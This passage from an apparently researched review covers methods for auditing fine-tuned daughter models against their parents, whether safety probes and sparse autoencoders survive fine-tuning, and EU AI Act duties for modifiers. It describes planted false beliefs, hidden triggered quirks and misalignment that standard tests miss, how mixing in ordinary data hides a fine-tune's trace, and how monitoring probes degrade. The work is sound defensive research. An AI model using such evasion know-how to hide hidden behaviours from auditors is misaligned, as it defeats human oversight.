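A grade of 2 means that the agent recognised the broad aim. For a daughter that had learned false baking advice, naming the subject was enough for a 2, and higher grades required specific claims such as the wrong oven temperature. So the lens usually revealed the broad aim, but it revealed most of the details in less than a third of cases.

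The lens also worked without the daughter's immediate parent. For ten daughters with false beliefs, the researchers compared each daughter with the pretrained model instead of its parent, the chat model. The difference then included all the chat training, but the agent's grades were not significantly lower. For narrow fine-tuning like this, an auditor who lacks the immediate parent may be able to use the pretrained model instead.

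#### Why mixed data hides the trace

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. The training examples in these experiments shared a theme, so a daughter could improve its predictions by always leaning towards that theme. The researchers tested this on daughters of three models by replacing the part of the activations that contained the trace with the parent's values. On average, the daughters of all three models became worse at predicting their training data, while those of two models became better at predicting ordinary text.

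If that is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 training examples about false facts and added ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten examples reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of the two, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. The daughters still learned the false facts, although the Llama daughters learned them less well.

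An amateur who fine-tunes a Qwen model only on legal contracts might leave a readable trace, because the training resembles that in the experiment. But many developers mix in general data to preserve a model's other skills, and anyone who wants to hide the training's purpose could do the same. The lens revealed little or no trace of broad chat training, and a partial trace in models adapted to a domain such as medicine or food.

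The lens may also fail in some of the cases that ordinary safety tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained a GPT-4o daughter on recipes, only 20% of which were harmful, and it gave misaligned answers about fishing trips but not in standard tests. Nobody has reported trying the lens on that daughter, and outsiders can't, because OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights. If harmless recipes have the same effect as web text, the lens would probably reveal little more than that the daughter had learned about cooking.

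### Comparing models from different families

The methods so far compare a daughter with an ancestor of the same architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the crosscoder to models from different developers, and the Anthropic post describes their results. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up passages. They also reserved some features for each model. A reserved feature has a column in only one of the two decoders, so training can't turn it into a shared feature even if that would reduce the error for both models.

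They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, then OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it made the model produce propaganda. Amplifying a feature in Llama made the model claim American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

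Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the procedure five times and found the Communist Party feature every time and the American one four times, so these findings were not a matter of luck in a single run. The method can flag thousands of other features, however, and the repeated runs do not show how many of those are real differences. In a test with artificial data, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of the true differences but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

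Anthropic says the method "does not determine their origin". The developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its data. One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, may instead have inherited it. As its name indicates, the model descends from the Qwen3 family, and it has a Communist Party feature that works like the one in Qwen3-8B. Anthropic presents this as a replication of the earlier finding. The similarity is good evidence that the method works consistently, but weak evidence that two Chinese companies independently trained the same behaviour into their models.

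The distilled model could also have learned the behaviour from its teacher, DeepSeek's R1. Comparing the distilled model with its parent could help to separate these explanations. If the parent already had the feature, inheritance would be the simpler explanation; otherwise, the fine-tuning would be the likely source. Checks such as latent scaling would be important because a feature that was only weak in the parent might look like one DeepSeek had added.

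### Agents that compare models by conversation

An auditor without access to either model's internals can still compare their answers. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that sends prompts to two models, requests up to five answers to each prompt, and uses the answers to choose its next prompts. After at most ten rounds, it must report a consistent difference or report that it found none. The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting points.

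The agent found small but real differences in behavior. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, often named the hero of a short story Elias Thorne. Other differences were more relevant to safety. When refusing to explain how to make a weapon, Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When the agent compared two identical models, it seldom reported a difference.

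The researchers also planted quirks, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was better at discovering what a model did differently than at discovering what triggered the behavior. This is a serious weakness if the trigger is rare, because the agent must write a prompt that contains it before it can observe the quirk.

One of their experiments comes close to directly testing how much access to the parent helps. They made subtle changes to a model's answers, such as making them 10% longer or changing the indentation of Python code. They gave one agent both the changed and the unchanged model, and another agent only the changed one. The agent with both did better for almost every combination of change and condition. The changes were harmless and involved no fine-tuning, so the advantage might be different for a daughter that gives dangerous advice.

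The agent missed the intended change in an actual fine-tune. It compared Gemma-2-9b with a daughter that other researchers had trained to assume the user was a woman. It reported instead that the daughter gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer mentioned that it was an AI when discussing medical problems. Google DeepMind's team checked several of these differences and believes they are real. The team attributes the miss to the daughter's many unintended changes rather than to the agent. But daughters on Hugging Face probably have side effects too, and an auditor would want to know about both the missing AI disclosure and the assumption about the user's sex.

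#### Using token probabilities

If both models return scores for possible next tokens, the auditor can detect changes that are too small to show in the answers. Suppose the parent scores "dog" 1.2 and "cat" 1.0, and the daughter scores them 1.6 and 1.5. Both models choose "dog", but the score for "cat" has risen by 0.5 and the score for "dog" by 0.4. If the auditor adds three times each increase to the daughter's score for that word, "cat" gets 3.0 and "dog" gets 2.8, so the amplified daughter writes "cat".

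In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use this kind of amplification at every token. They leave out the usual chat format and start the text with a vague opening, so they don't need to guess what the daughter learned. They report that their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, recovers specific planted facts and outperforms activation-based methods, including the Activation Difference Lens. *Diff Mining* (2026) also compares the two models' scores, but it does so on a collection of texts and ranks the tokens by how much the fine-tuning seems to have favoured them.

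These results weaken the case for using internals to find out what a narrowly trained daughter has learned. The auditor still needs token scores from both models, and most of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach did not provide them.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, describes in words how a daughter differs from its parent. They first make thousands of daughters of one parent, each with a known change, such as a preference for basketball that appears only after a secret code. They then train a single LoRA adapter so that any of these daughters, with the adapter attached, correctly answers a question about its change. Finally, they attach the adapter to a daughter not used in training and ask, "What topic were you trained on?"

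Training used 4,660 daughters and testing used 100. For Qwen3-4B, the method's answers about hidden topics scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for asking the daughters directly without the adapter and 1.38 for having another model guess from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 LoRA daughters, but it also worked on higher ranks and, less reliably for Qwen3-4B, on full fine-tunes.

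Its scope is narrow, however. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the news story that a daughter had learned. It scored 4.22 on that task, but on hidden topics it scored 1.22, no better than asking directly. The hidden-topic adapter did just as badly on news stories. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes, found none of them in 100 attempts on each of five models. An auditor could therefore learn that a daughter has a hidden interest in basketball without learning what triggers it.

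Of these methods, this one best suits large families. Making thousands of training daughters is expensive, but the developer of a popular parent could do it once and publish the adapter. Auditors would then need only a few seconds for each new daughter. Real daughters change in many ways at once, so the adapter would need far more varied training. Goel and colleagues also warn that attaching the adapter could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

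### Which methods need the parent's weights

| Method | Needed from the parent | Needed from the daughter | Work for each new daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoders, including Delta-Crosscoder | weights | weights | train a new crosscoder |
| Autoencoder trained on differences | weights | weights | train a new autoencoder |
| Activation Difference Lens | weights | weights | run both models on 10,000 short texts |
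| Contrastive Decoding Diffing, Diff Mining | token scores | token scores | generate or score text with both models |
| Conversational agents | answers | answers | run the agent, typically many times |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | weights, to train the adapter | weights | attach the adapter and ask |

Access to the daughter is often harder to get than access to the parent. An outside auditor could compare Composer 2 with its parent, Kimi K2.5, only by talking to them. Cursor has both sets of weights, so it could use any of the methods in the table.

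The auditor must also choose the right parent. If Aegis-SFT-DPO came from the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, a crosscoder that compared it with Meta's instruct model might show refusal features as missing, even though its actual parent never had them.

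## Whether interpretability tools built for the parent still work on the daughter

Training a new crosscoder for every daughter takes a lot of computing, so auditors would rather reuse the probes and sparse autoencoders already built for the parent. To test whether a probe still works, a researcher fits it to the parent, freezes it, and applies it to the daughter's activations on the same test prompts. Suppose its AUC is 0.95 on the parent and 0.80 on the daughter. The researcher can then fit a new probe to the daughter. If the new probe also reaches 0.95, fine-tuning has only moved the information that the old one relied on. If it reaches only 0.80, some of that information is no longer in a form that a simple classifier can use.

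Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much accuracy a frozen probe loses.

### Probes after quantisation and LoRA

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, concerns a high-stakes situation, contains personal information, or should be refused. For refusal, Duan used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in a safe question about how to kill a Python process and an unsafe one about how to kill a person.

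The daughters came from twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, three of them available only for Qwen. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information. Another three were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a four-bit copy of the parent. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 cases.

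| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These percentages are less precise than they look because they come from only 21 daughters, and just eight separate rounds of fine-tuning once the merged copies are left out. Duan did repeat the safety training with different random seeds and got similar losses.

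The losses also depended on the property.

| Property | Median AUC on the parent | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

This table includes the quantised daughters, which account for 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, the rate of large drops was therefore at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal. Some of the adapters were trained to remove personal information from text, and that training may have changed the activations that the privacy probes used.

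A small change in AUC can also mean a larger loss in practice. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless prompts, the median harmfulness probe caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts in the daughter than in the parent.

Duan trained a program to predict which probes would fail, so that auditors would not have to check every one. It uses only information available before anyone tests the daughter, such as the kind of update and the probe's accuracy on the parent. The program ranked the risks well for kinds of update absent from its training data, but for a new parent it did only slightly better than a table of average losses, so it may be of little use for a new model family.

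### Repairing a probe without labels

In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to the daughters, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Most of the information was therefore still in the activations. This makes it possible to repair an old probe without any labelled examples:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through parent and daughter, and record both models' activations at the probe's layer.
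2. Find the matrix A that best converts the daughter's activations into the parent's.
3. For each new prompt, multiply the daughter's activations by A and give the result to the frozen probe.

In a simplified example, each activation list has two numbers, and the parent's first number is high when a prompt contains personal information. The probe uses only that number. If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers, the probe reads the wrong one and may do no better than chance. One prompt then gives (3, 1) in the parent and (1, 3) in the daughter, and another gives (0, 2) in the parent and (2, 0) in the daughter. A matrix A fitted to these pairs can reverse the swap without labels for which prompts contain personal information. If fine-tuning had instead replaced the first number with zero and kept no trace of it elsewhere, no matrix could recover it.

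Duan tried the repair on 216 cases. The probe did not need it in 105 of them, and the repair worked in the other 111. Success required only recovering half the lost AUC or reaching 0.70, but typical results were much better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the repair brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the parent. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the probes got much worse.

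There are theoretical reasons to expect such a repair to work. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, at a network's final step, equivalent computations can differ by an affine change of the hidden coordinates (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such maps to carry features between language models of different sizes, a harder task than matching a parent to its daughter.

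However, a repaired probe does not show that the daughter still uses the information it detects. For example, a probe can detect a phone number in the prompt whether or not the daughter has learned to protect the number, so a detection does not indicate that the daughter is about to reveal it.

The repair may also save less work than it seems. Whether a prompt contains personal information doesn't depend on the model, so an auditor can label a few hundred prompts once, then run them through every daughter and fit a new probe each time. Avoiding labels matters more for properties of the model's own behaviour, such as whether an answer is a lie, because each daughter gives different answers, which need their own labels. Duan's repair test covered only properties of prompts.

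### How a boundary can survive a rotation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four pretrained models to separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, and found almost no loss when applying them to two daughters of each model. One daughter was DeepSeek's distilled model, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the other was the developer's own chat model. Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of prompt they had not been trained on, so that they could not rely on familiar wording.

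Tsatsos also calculated a safety direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on safe prompts from its average activations on unsafe ones, then measured the angle between the parent's direction and the daughter's.

| Parent | AUC on the parent | Change in distilled model | Angle | Change in chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
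| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

A fixed probe can still work after a rotation of 35°, and a two-dimensional example with a 30° rotation shows why. Suppose unsafe prompts cluster around the point (1, 0) in the parent and safe prompts around (−1, 0), and the probe flags everything to the right of the vertical line through zero. Fine-tuning then rotates both clusters by 30° around the origin, moving the unsafe cluster to (0.87, 0.50) and the safe one to (−0.87, −0.50). The old boundary still runs between them, but the horizontal distance between their centres has shrunk from 2 to 1.73, so a few more prompts end up on the wrong side. Only at 90° would both centres lie on the boundary, leaving the probe no better than chance.

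In general, a rotation by an angle θ leaves a share cos θ of the separation. If both clusters are round and equally spread out,

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the centres divided by the spread, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. An AUC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.87 after a 30° rotation. The probes did slightly better than this in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, whereas the angles predicted 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation probably affected directions to which the probe gives no weight, though four models are too few to be sure.

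The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. The rotation is also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

The result also held on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. But the probes were already weaker there on the parents, scoring 0.669 to 0.840, while a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts scored 0.640. If a probe mostly responds to alarming words, it may transfer well because every daughter has to represent the words in its input. That can't be the whole explanation on XSTest, where the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20.

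The reported loss is very small, but it may not be zero. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the XSTest result is compatible with a loss of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger. A new probe would also often have done better than the parent's. On the distilled Llama model, the new probe reached 0.930, compared with 0.897 for the parent's.

### Why the two studies disagree

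| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | two chat models | four pretrained models |
| Training | LoRA and QLoRA | distillation on 800,000 samples, or the developer's chat training |
| Property | four, including personal information | safe or unsafe |
| Activations | final token of a prompt in chat format | average of the last eight tokens of plain text |
| Layers | six fixed layers | the layer that worked best on training prompts |
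| Test prompts | held-out examples from the same dataset | unseen types of XSTest prompt, and OR-Bench |

The studies nearly agree on the one set of prompts they share, XSTest, where Duan's refusal probes had a median loss of only 0.005. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the other properties, above all personal information.

The AUC scale exaggerates the differences between properties. By the formula above, a rotation of 35° would lower the AUC of a typical refusal probe (0.993) by about 0.015 and that of a typical privacy probe (0.848) by about 0.05. Only the second would count, or nearly count, as a large drop. The scale explains only part of the gap, because many privacy probes lost far more than 0.05.

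Other research also suggests that whether a tool transfers depends on the property it targets. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements was similar in pretrained models and their chat versions, and worked in both. The refusal direction changed, and the pretrained model's version had limited effect in the chat model. This is consistent with the stability of Duan's refusal probes, because those started from models that had already learned to refuse, and they distinguished kinds of prompt rather than controlling answers. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes from pretrained models sometimes worked on the chat versions but clearly failed on some subjects.

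But the property can't explain everything. Duan's harmfulness probes got much worse in at least half of the fine-tuned cases, while Tsatsos's probes lost at most 0.015 on OR-Bench, which also tests for harmful requests. The amount of training can't easily explain the difference either, since distillation on 800,000 samples should change a model more than a small adapter does. An unusually high learning rate for the adapters might explain it.

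The token position of the activations is a more promising explanation. The final token of a chat prompt usually belongs to the format rather than the user's question, and comes just before the answer. Fine-tuning mainly changes answers, so it may affect that token more than the words of the question. In a check of 12 cases, Duan found that probes applied to the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes applied to the prompt. The choice of layer seems less important, since Tsatsos tested a simpler probe at every layer and found a loss of at most 0.030.

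A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would run Duan's four sets of prompts through Tsatsos's twelve models and record activations both at the final token in chat format and as an average over plain text. If the privacy probes failed with both methods, the cause would be the property being probed. If the harmfulness probes failed only at the final token, the cause would be the token position. If neither set of probes failed, the likely causes would be the starting model and the LoRA training, which the researchers could test by training the same adapters on both the pretrained and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

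### Alarms that need a new threshold

A probe can keep its AUC and still need a new threshold, because fine-tuning may shift all its scores in the same direction. Something like this seems to have happened in the distilled models, where Tsatsos's probes, at their default threshold, flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 29% to 42% in the pretrained models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports worse failures after fine-tuning on harmful examples. In 49 of 72 cases, frozen probes kept an AUC of at least 0.75 but classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Choosing a new threshold using harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so an auditor should check that threshold on harmful prompts as well.

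### Sparse autoencoders on chat models

A sparse autoencoder takes far more compute to train than a probe, so reusing one saves more. In July 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether autoencoders trained on pretrained models could reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as before, and 0% means it does as badly as when all the activations are set to zero. For Mistral-7B, the parent's autoencoder scored 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model itself scored 99.01%.

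These scores make the reconstructions look better than they are because the baseline sets a whole layer to zero. That raised the model's prediction error from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually different from the base model's. In the other models, the autoencoders could not reconstruct a few activations with extreme values, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks.

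Training the parent's autoencoder on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem with extreme values in Mistral-7B. That is less than 1% of the 800 million tokens used to train it from scratch. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the adapted autoencoder's features were still as easy to interpret.

### Features that respond to new contexts

An auditor uses an autoencoder mainly for its labels, which can become wrong even if the reconstruction stays good. For example, after the parent is fine-tuned for customer service, a feature labelled "French cities" might also become active on delivery addresses in general. Its decoder column would be unchanged and would still help reconstruct the activations, but an auditor relying on the label would think the daughter was processing something about France.

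*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such changes between six pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and their chat versions. The parent's autoencoder left 7% to 8% more of the variation in activations unexplained when applied to the chat model on conversations. About five points of this increase came from switching to conversational text, and only two or three from switching to the chat model.

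They then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. For each token they calculated

overlap = (features active in both models) / (features active in at least one)

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 features are active at a time, an overlap of 0.25 means the models share 40 and each has 60 that the other lacks. Across the whole range, they share about 18 to 67.

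The difference was especially large for refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the parent and the 64 that responded most in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. Some of this difference may come from the prompt format, because they took the parent's activations at a line break and the chat model's at the end of its chat template. Still, an auditor who monitored the parent's 64 features in the chat model would probably miss most of the features that now matter for refusal.

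Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new contexts. This fits the evidence that daughters often build on their parents' mechanisms, but it is a problem for anyone reusing the parent's labels, because a feature keeps its old label even when its role has changed.

Features can also change a lot when the raw activations barely change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on tasks such as mathematics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or higher. The similarity between the lists of features stayed above 0.87 at an early layer but fell as low as 0.557 at a late layer. One reason may be that a feature becomes active only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a small change from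 0.9 to 1.1 switches the feature on. Chopra also found changes in features unrelated to the training task.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mostly affected a small subset of them. If that is typical, an auditor might not need to relabel the whole dictionary. She could run the parent and daughter on the same text, find the features whose activity changed most, and read new examples of only those. She should also check any feature that her conclusions depend on, even if its average activity is unchanged, because it may be active just as often but on different text.

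### Compressed models

Quantisation hardly affected Duan's probes, but it can damage individual features. Duan's *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) applied a frozen autoencoder to Gemma-2-2B after rounding the model's weights. At seven bits, perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between) improved slightly, yet 18.7% of the active features had degraded. At six bits, perplexity also improved by one measure, but only 51.3% of the features survived. A probe adds up thousands of activations, so small rounding errors may largely cancel out, whereas a single feature is less protected from them. The rounding was also cruder than some of the methods in the probe study.

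Pruning, another way to compress a model, sets some of its weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They found that the original autoencoders worked nearly as well on the pruned models as new ones did.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report similarly good reconstruction, even for a model that had practically lost the ability to predict text. They removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights using Wanda, a method that takes account of which weights the model uses most, and the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. Google's autoencoder for the original model still left only 2.4% of the variation in the pruned model's activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. This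 may be because a few very large activations account for most of the variation and survive pruning.

The same researchers trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for matching features. Rare features survived more often than common ones. When they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. This might help auditors if dangerous subjects seldom come up in ordinary text. But the features that survived had no more influence on the model's output than those that did not.

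Labels can be unreliable even before anyone makes a daughter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal autoencoders with versions that keep part of the network fixed at random values. The partly random versions got similar scores for interpretability, and some matched the normal ones on reconstruction. An auditor who has a good reconstruction and a plausible label should therefore still test the label by steering the daughter.

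### One autoencoder for a whole family

Researchers can train one autoencoder on the parent and its daughters together instead of reusing the parent's. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and successive versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each feature then has the same direction in every version, and the autoencoder can also learn features that appear only after reinforcement learning.

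Most of the change was in about ten features, mainly at late layers. The features that grew stronger were related to formatting, such as line breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Under strict marking, which requires both a correct answer and the expected format, adding their directions to the original model's activations raised its score from 5% to 19%, close to the fully trained version's 17.5%. Much of the apparent progress in mathematics therefore came from putting answers in the expected format.

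A shared autoencoder covers only the models whose activations were used to train it, which is a drawback for an auditor of a large family. In a family that grows as fast as Qwen's, it would soon be out of date. Training it also requires the weights of every daughter, including those that companies keep private.

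## Who must document and test a daughter model under current law

A company that keeps a daughter's weights private may still have to account for it to a regulator. The EU's AI Act puts this duty on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act requires adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

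The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this.

### The one-third threshold

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the daughter's provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

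For some dense large language models, which use all their weights for every token, the guidelines offer this approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Llama-3.1-8B is a dense model, and training its 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, a developer would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens.

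Even DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B falls far below the threshold. If its 800,000 training samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek made three passes over them, the fine-tuning took about 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/400 of the threshold. The computing used to generate the samples with R1 doesn't count, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights.

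Quantisation involves no training, so a company that only quantises a model does not become its provider under this test. For merged models, the Commission counts the computing used to train all the combined weights when it estimates whether the result has systemic risk. It has not specified in its guidelines whether the one-third test counts computing the same way. If it does, an amateur who uses a laptop to average two models that took equal amounts of computing to train could pass the threshold without training anything.

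Composer 2 probably passes the threshold. A Cursor executive said that a quarter of the computing behind it went into its parent, Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used three times as much computing as went into the parent, which is nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably its provider.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Cursor would describe its own training and summarise its own data, and anyone who wanted to know about Kimi's pretraining would have to ask Moonshot. If the parent has systemic risk, the daughter counts as having it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks.

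If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the parent took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a parent with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For Llama-3.1-8B, this substitute would be about a seventh of the true threshold. A developer that withholds the parent's computing figure can therefore increase modifiers' duties, although training on 100 million tokens would still fall far below the substitute threshold.

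The Commission first considered a much lower, fixed threshold. In its April 2025 draft, this was about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. An 8-billion-weight model reaches that after about 60 billion tokens of training. In the final guidelines, the Commission argues that a relative threshold is fairer because the same training data takes more computing on a larger model. It also concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

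The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can revise them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A review of compute thresholds was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission's published guidance still gives one third as the figure.

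### Responsibility below the threshold

When a provider alters its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is technically a daughter of Llama-3.1-8B, but the two are legally one model. Meta must keep that model's documentation up to date. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before the duties began in August 2025.

Fine-tuning services are harder to classify, because the customer chooses the training data but the company running the service keeps the weights. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model, so the company might have to cover its customers' daughter models in its own documentation.

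The guidelines name no responsible party when someone other than the original provider makes a daughter with little computing. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible. The law firm sees an exception if the modifier puts the daughter on the market under its own name or trademark. Taken literally, the exception could cover a great many models on Hugging Face, since uploaders usually give their fine-tunes new names. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A court might have to decide which reading is right.

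Hugging Face is not the provider of the models it hosts. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no charge, are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. An open daughter model that exceeded the threshold might therefore come with a public list of data sources but no test results.

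### Daughters in high-risk uses

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. These rules depend on what a system is for, so a system built on a daughter model can be subject to heavy duties even if training the daughter took very little computing.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it only wrote a prompt template and did not change the model's weights. A company that fine-tuned a Qwen model to rank applicants would also be the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks requirements such as risk management, data quality, human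 oversight and accuracy.

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk also becomes the provider of the altered system and must have it assessed again. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr lists distillation and fine-tuning on different data among the changes that might qualify.

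It is unclear whether many ordinary changes to a model require a new assessment. An employer might retrain its recruiting model every year on the latest applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. A vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Such changes need no new assessment if the original one already covered them, which gives vendors a reason to describe future updates broadly. It is also unclear whether an employer becomes a provider when its staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary chatbot users into providers of high-risk systems. When he wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidance on these questions.

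These high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives the dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

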